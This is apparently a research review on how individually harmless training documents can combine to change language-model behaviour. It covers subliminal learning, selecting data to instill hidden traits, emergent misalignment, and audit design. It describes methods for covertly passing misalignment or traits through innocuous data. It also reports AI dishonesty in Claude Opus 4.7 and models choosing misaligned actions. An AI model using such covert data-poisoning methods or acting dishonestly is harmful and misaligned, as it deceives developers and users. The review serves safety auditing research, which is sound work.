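They hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of the concept and mechanisms that use it, so fine-tuning only has to steer the activations towards that representation. Once the model links "City 50337" to Paris, it can use whatever else it knows about Paris, including the food. This would explain how a model can answer questions unlike anything in its fine-tuning set. It would also mean that scattered documents mostly teach a model to apply concepts it already has. That is only limited reassurance, because a model pretrained on trillions of tokens already has many concepts.

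Whether the same documents teach a model a hidden fact can depend on the training method. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer instead of one, the model almost completely failed to identify the cities and functions.

The hidden fact can also be about the model itself. Evans describes a model that called itself "risk-loving" after training on documents that contained risky financial choices but never mentioned risk. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a similar case in which a model trained on insecure code could report that it writes insecure code.

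The conclusion a model draws can also be false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five language models and argue that a single mechanism, the association of concepts, produces correct generalizations when the concepts are causally related and false ones when they aren't. The dangerous dose in the clinic example is one such false conclusion. An auditor who checks only what validly follows from the documents would miss it.

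### Combinations across training stages

Documents from different stages of training can also have combined effects. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) invented three chatbots: Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of these habits but no examples of them. When shown a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German and asked for its name, the model answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no German replies. Inferring the name from the replies is abduction, or inference to the best explanation. The inference failed for the other two chatbots, and it failed entirely in the smaller GPT-4o mini.

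Their other experiment is closer to an auditor's problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers that used more and more words beginning with vowels but never mentioned Axolotl or described the behaviour. A model that had already trained on the chatbot descriptions, which contained no examples of the behaviour, reached 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds. A model without that earlier training needed all seven.

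Imran and colleagues are unsure how far abduction explains this. The model called itself Axolotl more often at first, but less and less often after the second round, while its use of vowels kept rising. The comparison model had no earlier fine-tuning, so some of the difference may come simply from having been fine-tuned before. If the effect is real, though, a company that reviews a customer's examples can't tell how strongly they will affect the model without knowing what it was already trained on.

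### Why two facts can be harder than thousands

For small models, joining two facts, as the clinic pages require, was much harder than locating a city from thousands of distances. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on the birth years of invented people and on statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The models learned these facts almost perfectly. But when a model with 13 billion parameters had to combine two of them to work out a person's birth year, it was right 5% of the time, which is chance for 20 possible years. Putting the two facts side by side in the same training text raised this only to 6%. With both facts in the prompt, the model was right every time.

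The main obstacle was retrieval. When Hu and colleagues trained the model to write out two people's birth years before judging whether they matched, its accuracy rose from about 51% to 93.5%. The same approach failed when the model had to recall who was linked to whom, which it never managed to do. Combining the clinic pages requires a similar link, from "our standard unit" to its definition, so a small model of 2024 might well have failed to combine them. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues also found that performance changes with the number of steps and sources in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained models on relations such as a < b and b < c, then asked about a < c.

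Hu and colleagues found that models combined facts better when they read the documents together than when they were trained on them. Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their task was different. In their task, thousands of distances all related to the same code name, so training could repeatedly strengthen one association. In Hu and colleagues' task, learning one person's birth year didn't require the model to use a fact about anyone else. If this explanation is right, having a model read documents together is a good way to catch short chains of facts, but training a model on them is better for catching a pattern spread thinly over thousands of documents.

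These limits partly reflect the age of the models tested. The largest model that Hu and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters. Ryan Greenblatt reported in 2025 that recent models can combine two or three facts from pretraining without writing out any steps, in a series of posts that Evans calls a notable update on past work. Treutlein and colleagues called the inductive form unreliable and sensitive to wording. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show it where safety is at stake, because real cases would need much more complex reasoning. But they were judging GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced.

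### What filtering leaves behind

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering out documents containing knowledge related to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about that knowledge when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and their general knowledge didn't suffer. This suggests that models can't easily reconstruct dangerous knowledge from hints. If they could, filtering out the documents that state it would achieve little.

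The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject. Further training tends to bring suppressed knowledge back quickly. Another safeguard, which disrupts a trained model's use of dangerous knowledge, wore off even under training on ordinary encyclopedia text. If the filtered models had pieced the knowledge together from hints but failed to express it, it should have resurfaced in the same way. They had apparently learned little of it from the remaining text.

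But the experiment didn't test the effect of scattered hints. The stricter filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search flagged, and the researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little. This probably removed many of the hints along with the explicit statements. The union argument implies that single-document review has to over-remove in this way. A narrower filter that deleted only explicit statements would be a fairer test of Treutlein and colleagues' worry.

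The type of knowledge matters too. Filtering should work best for isolated facts and worst for facts that can be inferred from many other documents. Little else in biology implies the result of a particular virology experiment, so a model that never reads the report has almost nothing to infer it from. A city's location has thousands of consequences, and a model can infer it from any few of them. The filtered models were also weak by the standards of 2025, and they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

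O'Brien and colleagues also added deliberately false biology texts to the training set to teach the models wrong answers. Training on these texts often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test questions. If so, the models may not have learned anything dangerous. But a reviewer who checked each text for accurate hazardous facts would have expected no rise in scores.

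O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text got much less consistent results, and some of their models became easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a propensity, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, is harder to filter out because a model can show it without precise knowledge.

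## Can many harmless documents add up to harmful behaviour?

Propensities are hard to filter out partly because it is hard to tell which documents teach them. In some experiments, the documents have no discernible connection to the propensity. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the best-known case, which they called subliminal learning, in a paper first posted in July 2025. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that another model generated, even though the data doesn't mention the trait.

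### Owls in lists of numbers

The experiment uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, gets a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's messages) telling it that it loves owls. The researchers ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as more numbers for a list. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), notes from a lecture at MIT, gives the example of a list that starts 693, 738, 556, which the teacher continues with 347 and 982. The researchers discard any reply that refers to the teacher's love of owls, then fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the rest without showing it the system prompt.

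*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' student models then named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. A liking for owls is harmless, but the method also passed on misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers want. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned teacher models to be broadly misaligned and had them write number lists. Students trained on the lists became misaligned too, even though the researchers had first removed numbers with negative associations.

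A person with a map could have found Paris from the distances in the cities experiment, but nobody could infer the teacher's bias towards owls from these numbers, because the connection exists only in a particular model's parameters. The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same parameters, and shuffling the numbers within the replies destroys it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains both findings by treating the teacher as essentially a random network. A bias changes such a network's outputs in an arbitrary way, and only a student with the same network can recover the bias from that change.

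*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a related trait can increase more in the student than the teacher's own trait does. A tester who asks only about the teacher's trait can therefore miss the effect.

### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simple version of the experiment, in which the student takes a single training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) both work through this case.

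Teacher and student start from the same parameters, and fine-tuning moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. For some unrelated prompt, let J be the list of numbers that gives how much the model's output changes as each parameter changes. The teacher's output on that prompt has then shifted by about J·d. The student trains to copy the teacher's output, and the step that closes the gap fastest is

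student's step = η (J·d) J

where η again sets the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own move is

d · (student's step) = η (J·d)²

A square is never negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's move, whatever the prompt is about. If the teacher's move was a training step that made "owl" a more likely answer, the student's step also makes it more likely or has no effect.

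Suppose a model has two parameters, with d = (3, 1) and, for some prompt, J = (1, −2). The output shifts by 3 − 2 = 1, and the student's step is proportional to (1, −2). This step moves the second parameter the wrong way, but its overlap with d is still positive, at 1. Over many varied prompts, the wrong-way movements tend to cancel, while the overlaps accumulate because none of them is negative. If the student starts from different parameters, its J differs from the teacher's. The overlap is then a product of two different numbers instead of a square, so it can be negative.

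Real training takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* emphasizes that the theorem is local. It doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, the overlap also shrinks when the student copies only a few outputs of a wide network. In the owl experiment, the teacher's parameters don't move because the teacher's trait comes from a system prompt.

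Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers system prompts. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" changes the teacher's activations in roughly the same way as adding a steering vector like those in the cities experiment. Students trained on the teacher's number lists learned a closely aligned vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the students picked up almost none of the trait. When they reset a trained student's activations along its learned vector, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared.

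This also helped the researchers predict which traits would transfer. On one model, directly adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change the model's stated preferences, and student models didn't learn to prefer those animals from number lists either.

The training signal in the lists was small but consistent, and the choice of optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) determined whether it built up. Under plain gradient descent, a few parameters with very large gradients overwhelmed it. The optimizer Adam rescales each parameter's update, which let the signal accumulate. In their experiments, Blank and colleagues saw traits transfer only when they trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. The same documents can therefore be harmful or harmless depending on how the model is trained.

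### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

Number lists are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary prose. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt telling it to love a certain animal, then asked it for faithful paraphrases of 1,000 sentences. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those scoring above 0.95. For sentences unrelated to animals, they also discarded paraphrases containing keywords linked to the animal. They fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples and compared them with copies fine-tuned on paraphrases generated without a system prompt.

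| Teacher's favourite animal | Change after unrelated sentences | Change after sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | no test |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | no test |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | no test |

One of the sentences against dolphins was "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." Student models trained on a dolphin-loving teacher model's paraphrases of such sentences came to prefer dolphins. A reviewer who judged the text by its meaning would have predicted the opposite, if anything. Neutral paraphrases of the same sentences produced no significant change, so frequent mention of dolphins wasn't the cause.

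The teachers might have softened the insults slightly. A manual check of suspicious dolphin paraphrases found seven cases of softening or reversal, about 0.3% of the accepted ones, which seems too few to explain an 18-point rise. But no person checked the rest, and subtler differences in meaning could remain. Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and owls showed no clear effect, although they had shown a strong one with number lists. The experiment always used the same model as teacher and student.

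Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated the text and testing that model for unwanted traits. This would catch a biased model without anyone having to find the bias in its writing, but it doesn't help if the text didn't come from a model.

### How weak correlations add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the paper on which the MIT lecture was based, produced similar effects just by choosing among existing documents. Their explanation starts from a regularity in the probabilities that language models assign. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a response r,

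log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is a list that depends only on the prompt and response. The angle brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Lists of about 10,000 entries capture much of the structure of these probabilities.

Subtracting the same formula with no system prompt gives a score for how strongly an example correlates with a behaviour:

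log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p) ≈ ⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p, r)⟩

If s is "You really love owls", the score is positive for any response that an owl-loving model is more likely to give. Most examples are unrelated to owls but still have a small positive or negative score. On this account, fine-tuning mainly moves the model's default list, φ(∅), in the direction of the sum of all the ψ lists in the training set. If that sum leans towards owls, the model starts to behave as if it had the system prompt.

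A small calculation shows how the lean can come to dominate. Suppose that each of 10,000 examples has a component of 0.02 in the owl direction and a component of 1 in some random, unrelated direction. In a single example, the unrelated part is 50 times larger. Added together, the owl parts come to 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. The unrelated parts mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of only about √10,000 = 100. The lean towards owls is now twice as large as everything else combined. (If the owl direction itself has length 1, each response is only about 2% likelier from an owl-loving model, which no reader would notice.)

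In this account, the documents' effects add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of harmful to harmless answers, but not in percentage points. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, and each of 1,000 documents adds 0.005 to the log-odds. The log-odds rise from −3.9 to 1.1, which corresponds to a rate of 75%. The first document alone raises the rate by only about 0.01 percentage points, so an auditor who multiplied that by 1,000 would expect a rise of 10 points instead of 73. Most of the rise therefore counts as interaction between documents when measured in percentage points, even though none of it does in log-odds.

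In an ordinary dataset, the positive and negative scores for a behaviour may roughly cancel. Aden-Ali and colleagues keep only the examples with the highest scores, a method they call logit-linear selection. They apply it to preference data, where each item has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training widens the gap in log probability between the two responses. An item's score is how much the system prompt widens that gap. If the preferred response leads by 2.0 without the system prompt and by 2.1 with it, the score is 0.1.

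Researchers took a general dataset meant for training helpful assistants, removed the examples directly related to the target behaviour, and selected from the rest. A model trained on selected English examples responded in Spanish. Other target behaviours included a preference for an animal and the persona of an evil ruler. The effects carried over between model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on data selected this way strengthens the target trait compared with training on a random subset.

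Selected preference data works across model families, while number lists mostly don't. Blank and colleagues draw a distinction that may explain the difference. Adding a vector to a model's activations has some effects that are similar in any model and others that are specific to that model. Ordinary prose could carry both kinds, while lists of numbers may carry only the model-specific kind.

The selected subset can be worse than the full dataset, which is a problem for auditors. A reviewer who accepts every document in the full set also accepts the subset, and tracing the documents' origins reveals nothing wrong because they all come from the same ordinary dataset. In principle, then, removing harmless documents can create harm. But Aden-Ali and colleagues selected their documents deliberately. An ordinary filter would have the same effect only if its decisions happened to correlate with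 some unwanted behaviour.

### Random numbers with no teacher

In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (November 2026), Long and Paulo went further by using data that carried no trait. They filled nearly 20,000 replies with random numbers between 0 and 999. For each number, they estimated whether learning to predict it would push Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, towards or away from naming the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained fresh copies of the model on the same replies, but skipped the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest away from elephants.

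The share of "elephant" answers rose from 17% to 80%. Skipping the numbers that pushed hardest towards elephants reduced the share almost to zero, while skipping numbers at random left it at about 20%. The method also raised "cat" from 2% to 54% but barely changed "polar bear".

Long and Paulo next addressed a dispute about where the signal is. According to Blank and colleagues, earlier researchers had traced subliminal learning to a sparse set of tokens at which teachers with different traits would make different predictions. If only a few tokens matter, an auditor might be able to find and remove them. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by their estimated push toward "elephant" and left out a different tenth of the ranking each time. The share of "elephant" answers rose steadily from 1% when they left out the most pro-elephant tenth to 50% when they left out the most anti-elephant tenth,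 so the effect came from numbers throughout the ranking.

The numbers that worked best differed between models, even those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, so a list of dangerous numbers for one model would be of little use for another.

### Does closeness to the training data explain it?

The explanations so far have training push a model in one general direction that affects its behaviour everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against this picture for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly. (The individual documents are already flawed in that case, so a good reviewer could reject them.)

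Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each prompt was from the average training prompt. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 before fine-tuning. Distance would probably predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well, because they averaged harmfulness over groups of prompts and reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest.

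Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had similar "misalignment directions" in their activations, but the direction from insecure code was unrelated to either. In one case, removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

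This is a serious problem for any theory with one universal direction for misalignment. It is less of a problem for the log-linear account, which gives each behaviour its own direction. It also doesn't explain subliminal learning, where training on lists of numbers changes a model's answers to questions about favourite animals, even though the lists and the questions don't look at all close.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution about simple explanations. Its experiments seemed to show that a few well-behaved examples could almost immediately undo emergent misalignment, but differences in response length explained most of the apparent effect. No reviewer would reject a document for its length or format, but both can affect what a model learns from the whole set.

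### Stories about AI in pretraining

All of these experiments used fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model pretrained on many stories about badly behaved AI systems comes to behave like them. The stories describe the bad behaviour openly, but each is harmless on its own.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model got unfiltered text, and another got text with most discussion of AI removed by a word filter. Two more got the unfiltered text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI system chose well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other. The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible actions, one of them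 misaligned.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions used to write the documents | Misaligned choices, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and it also appears with new questions, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answers. The evidence for harm is much weaker. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a slight preference for the aligned action. The documents about badly behaved AI removed that preference on the questions used to write them and had no effect on the new ones.

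Filtering lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, even though it reviewed documents one at a time. Adding good examples lowered it further, to 9%, and doing both gave about the same result as adding good examples alone. If the combined rate is taken as 9%, the interaction is 9 − 31 − 9 + 45 = +14 points, so the two measures overlap on the percentage scale. Some overlap is expected, because adding the two reductions together would give an impossible rate of −5%. If each measure instead multiplied the rate, the prediction would be about 6%, close to the actual result. These figures are weak evidence of how individual documents combine, because they concern two changes to a whole dataset.

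The effect of the added documents also depended on later training. Tice and colleagues put all the models through the same post-training, which teaches a model to act as a helpful and safe assistant. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was now less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. An auditor who tested the models only before post-training would have ranked these two in the wrong order.

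OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether the effect extends to a stronger model and more realistic situations. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and left a third as it was. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training that might hide the differences.

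On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the two models trained on extra documents mostly scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the third model. On one of these tests, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. When the models carried out multi-step tasks as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

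The researchers suspect that any training on text about AI alignment makes the subject more salient to a model, however the stories end. They also caution that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that adding the documents earlier might work better. Timing is probably not the whole explanation, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added only in the last 10% of the base model's training. The effect of such documents seems to fade as tests become less like them, much as Li and colleagues found for emergent misalignment. A harm score based on questions close to the training data can therefore overstate how harmful a model will be in use.

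### Business training for Claude Opus 4.7

The development of Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 included training focused on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8.

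The evidence comes up in a discussion of Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with 500 dollars. Andon Labs found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the concerning behaviour that earlier models showed, but Opus 4.8 was also easier to scam and worse at negotiating. At the highest effort setting, it ended the year with about 2,992 dollars, compared with 10,937 dollars for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without the dishonesty.

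We can conclude only that training meant to teach something useful had a harmful side effect. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone examined the training material item by item, so some tasks may have rewarded dishonesty in ways a careful reviewer would have spotted. It also doesn't say how it made the discovery, or how dishonest the same model would have been with and without this training. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 can't isolate the effect of this training, because the two models may differ in other ways.

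### Accumulation or interaction?

Long and Paulo provide the most direct evidence of accumulation, because they left out separate parts of the data and found an effect from each part of the ranking. But the parts were not fully independent, and a number's effect seems to depend partly on what the model has learned from the others. When they used the untrained model to estimate each number's push, instead of one that had already trained on all the lists, skipping the numbers that pushed away from elephants raised the share of "elephant" answers only to between 25% and 28%.

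The experiments on number lists, paraphrases and selected preference data compare one whole training set with another. Accumulation is a good explanation of their results, and both the one-step theorem and the log-linear account support it. But the researchers didn't measure each document's effect and add them up. The same is true of Tice and colleagues' experiments with stories about AI, which compared whole collections of documents. Anthropic's account of Opus 4.7 has too little detail to show whether it measured separate effects or compared whole training sets.

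To isolate an interaction between two groups of documents, a researcher has to compare models trained on neither group, on each group separately and on both. None of these studies did that with two groups of harmless documents and a harmful behaviour. Heidari and colleagues' comparison of additive and interaction models is still the better evidence for interaction, but it covered facts and reasoning tasks. No controlled experiment of this kind has yet shown a harmful equivalent of the two clinic pages.

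## How many combinations are there, and must an audit check them all?

With no real example of a harmful pair to go by, an auditor has little idea which documents to examine together. The obvious answer is to check every combination. A set of n documents contains

n(n − 1)/2

pairs, because each document can go with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. More generally, the number of groups of k documents is

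C(n, k) = n(n − 1)(n − 2) … (n − k + 1) / k!

where k! = 1 × 2 × … × k is the number of orders in which k documents can appear. The number of groups of any size is 2ⁿ, because each document is either in the group or out of it.

| | 1,000 documents | 1,000,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 499,500 | about 500 billion |
| Triples | about 166 million | about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Groups of ten | about 2.6 × 10²³ | about 2.8 × 10⁵³ |
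| Groups of any size | a number with 302 digits | a number with 301,030 digits |

Checking every pair among a million documents would take about 15,800 years at one second per pair, and checking every triple at the same rate would take about 5.3 billion years. Training order adds even more possibilities. A model can train on ten documents in 3.6 million different orders, and the number of possible orders for a thousand documents has 2,568 digits.

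But these figures give the cost of checking combinations one at a time, and an audit doesn't have to work that way.

### Reading in batches

Someone who reads 1,000 documents together sees 499,500 pairs at once. *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) studies how few batches of a fixed size can cover every pair. In a set of a million documents, each document must share a batch with each of the 999,999 others. A batch of 1,000 pairs it with only 999 of them, so it must appear in at least 1,001 batches. Across all million documents, that requires at least 1.001 billion placements, or 1,001,000 batches of 1,000.

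One of their constructions, trimmed to fit, comes within 2% of this minimum. It arranges the documents in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and treats each straight line through the grid as a batch. As in Shamir's scheme, the arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 1,009, so lines wrap around. Any two documents then lie on exactly one line, and no line contains more than 1,000 documents. This gives 1,019,072 batches.

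At one second per document, the minimum number of batches would take about 32 years to read instead of 15,800. That is still 1,001 times the work of reading each document once. Covering every triple would take at least a billion batches. A reader can also fail to connect the two clinic pages when both are in the same batch. Reading a random sample of batches takes less time but misses some pairs.

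### Training on random halves

A model can be trained on far more documents than a person can read. Suppose an auditor tosses a coin for each of a million documents to select about half of them, then trains a model on that half. The probability that it contains both documents of a given pair is 1/4. If the auditor draws r halves independently, the probability that none of them contains both documents is (3/4)ʳ.

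The union bound states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance that r halves miss any pair at all is therefore at most

500 billion × (3/4)ʳ

which first falls below 1 at r = 94, where it is about 0.9. Some choice of 94 halves must therefore contain every pair, or the chance of missing one would be 1. An auditor who wants a 99% chance of success without checking the choice needs 110 halves.

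For triples, each half has a 7/8 chance of missing a given triple, so the expected number missed by all r halves is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ × (7/8)ʳ, which first falls below 1 at r = 297. The number of halves needed grows slowly with the number of documents but quickly with the size of the group. Covering every pair among a billion documents takes only 142 halves, while covering every group of ten among a million documents takes about 126,000 by the same calculation.

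Designing the halves carefully works much better than choosing them at random. If the auditor divides the documents into four quarters, there are six ways to combine two quarters into a half. Any two documents come from at most two quarters, so at least one of the six halves contains both, however many documents there are. Gordon and colleagues describe a finite-geometry design that does the same for any three documents, using 14 halves that each combine four eighths of the collection.

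### One run already contains every combination

The simplest design is a single training run on the whole collection, which contains every pair, triple and larger group of documents. If the two clinic pages are in the collection, the model trains on both, whether or not anyone knows they belong together.

An auditor can find out whether a collection causes a particular harm by comparing the harm score of a model trained on all of it with that of a comparable model trained without it. The auditor doesn't need to test all 2ⁿ possible subsets, because the developer won't release a model trained on each one.

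The result applies only to the collection and training procedure that the auditor tested. Other documents can hide a harmful combination, for instance if a hundred pages state the correct dose so clearly that the model ignores the two clinics. If the developer later filters out those pages, the harm may appear. Similarly, in Aden-Ali and colleagues' experiments, a selected subset produced behaviour that the full dataset didn't. The order of training and the choice of optimizer can also change the outcome. A developer who changes any of these things needs to measure again, but only once per change rather than once for every combination.

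### Which behaviour, and on which prompts?

Training on the whole collection removes the need to guess which documents combine, but the tester still has to guess what the combination does, because the harm score measures one specified behaviour. The model recommends the dangerous dose 40% of the time when asked about the right medicine, so a tester who asks about that medicine will soon see the problem, but one who asks ten thousand questions about weapons and hacking won't.

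The number of possible tests is also enormous. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but nobody can list all the sensible ones either.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested fine-tuned models for 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and sampled 20 answers to each, for a total of 64,000 answers per model. This tests those 16 kinds of failure thoroughly but doesn't measure any others. The results also depend on the type of question. When the researchers removed suspect examples from a real training set, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed little improvement in an audit based on open-ended conversations.

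In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) say there are too many potential side effects to check, and a developer may not think to test for one until it does harm in the real world. They report that business training caused dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7, which was discovered only after the model was deployed. They also built thousands of small fine-tuning sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. One set contained everyday questions and answers, but the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised. Most of the sets changed more than one behaviour, so an auditor who finds one side effect can't assume it is the only one.

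Harmful behaviours often appear together, which gives some reason for optimism. Chen and colleagues had a language model read each dataset and score how coherently it pushed towards each kind of failure. A dataset's highest score correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds of failure that appeared after training. A short list of tests therefore has a good chance of detecting a collection that makes a model broadly worse, but it is much less likely to detect one that teaches it a wrong dose for one medicine.

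### Finding the documents responsible

When a test does reveal harm, a single run on the whole collection can't show which documents caused it, because every document was present. Removing suspicious documents by guesswork can make the harm worse. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports experiments on models that became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. Removing 20% of the bad examples could lower the rate of misalignment by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples were removed. There are more than 10²¹⁵ ways to remove 200 examples from a set of 1,000.

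To trace the harm, an auditor needs runs without documents as well as runs with them. Engineers plan such tests with a covering array, a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor that might matter, such as a switch that can be on or off. In an array of strength t, every combination of settings for any t columns appears in at least one row.

If the factors are documents, each either in or out of the training set, an array of strength 2 provides all four conditions for every pair: both documents, only the first, only the second, and neither. These are the conditions in the dosage example. In *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016), the exact formula for the smallest such array is the smallest number of rows N for which

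n ≤ C(N − 1, N/2), with N/2 rounded up

A million documents would need 24 training runs. The limit is C(23, 12) = 1,352,078 documents with 24 runs, but only C(22, 12) = 646,646 with 23. The 24 runs would include each of the 500 billion pairs in all four conditions.

Those 24 runs wouldn't be enough to identify a harmful pair, though. Even if every run gave a clear yes or no, 24 answers have only about 17 million possible patterns, far fewer than the number of pairs. Giving each pair its own pattern takes at least 39 runs. A real search would take many more, because harm scores are noisy and many other documents change from one run to the next.

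Auditors can reduce the number of combinations by grouping documents, for example by source. A hundred sources have 4,950 pairs, and ten runs are enough to test every pair in all four conditions (both sources included, neither included, only the first, only the second). But if two documents from the same source are harmful together, every run includes both or leaves both out, so the runs can't separate their effects.

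### The precedent from software testing

Software testers faced the same problem. A program with 34 on/off switches has 17 billion settings, and a bug may appear under only a few of them. Covering arrays reduce the work if bugs depend on only a few switches at a time. For ten switches, training slides from SBA Research (2019) show an array of 13 tests that covers all eight settings of every set of three switches. There are 120 such sets, so the 13 tests cover 960 combinations.

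This is useful only if a small t is enough. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from a large data-management system under development at NASA. They counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two. They compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server.

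No failure in any of these systems needed more than six conditions. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that 67% of failures in the NASA system needed only one condition. Tests of every pair of conditions would have caught 93% of the failures, and tests of every triple would have caught 98%. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, only three involved failures that needed more than two conditions, and the maximum was four.

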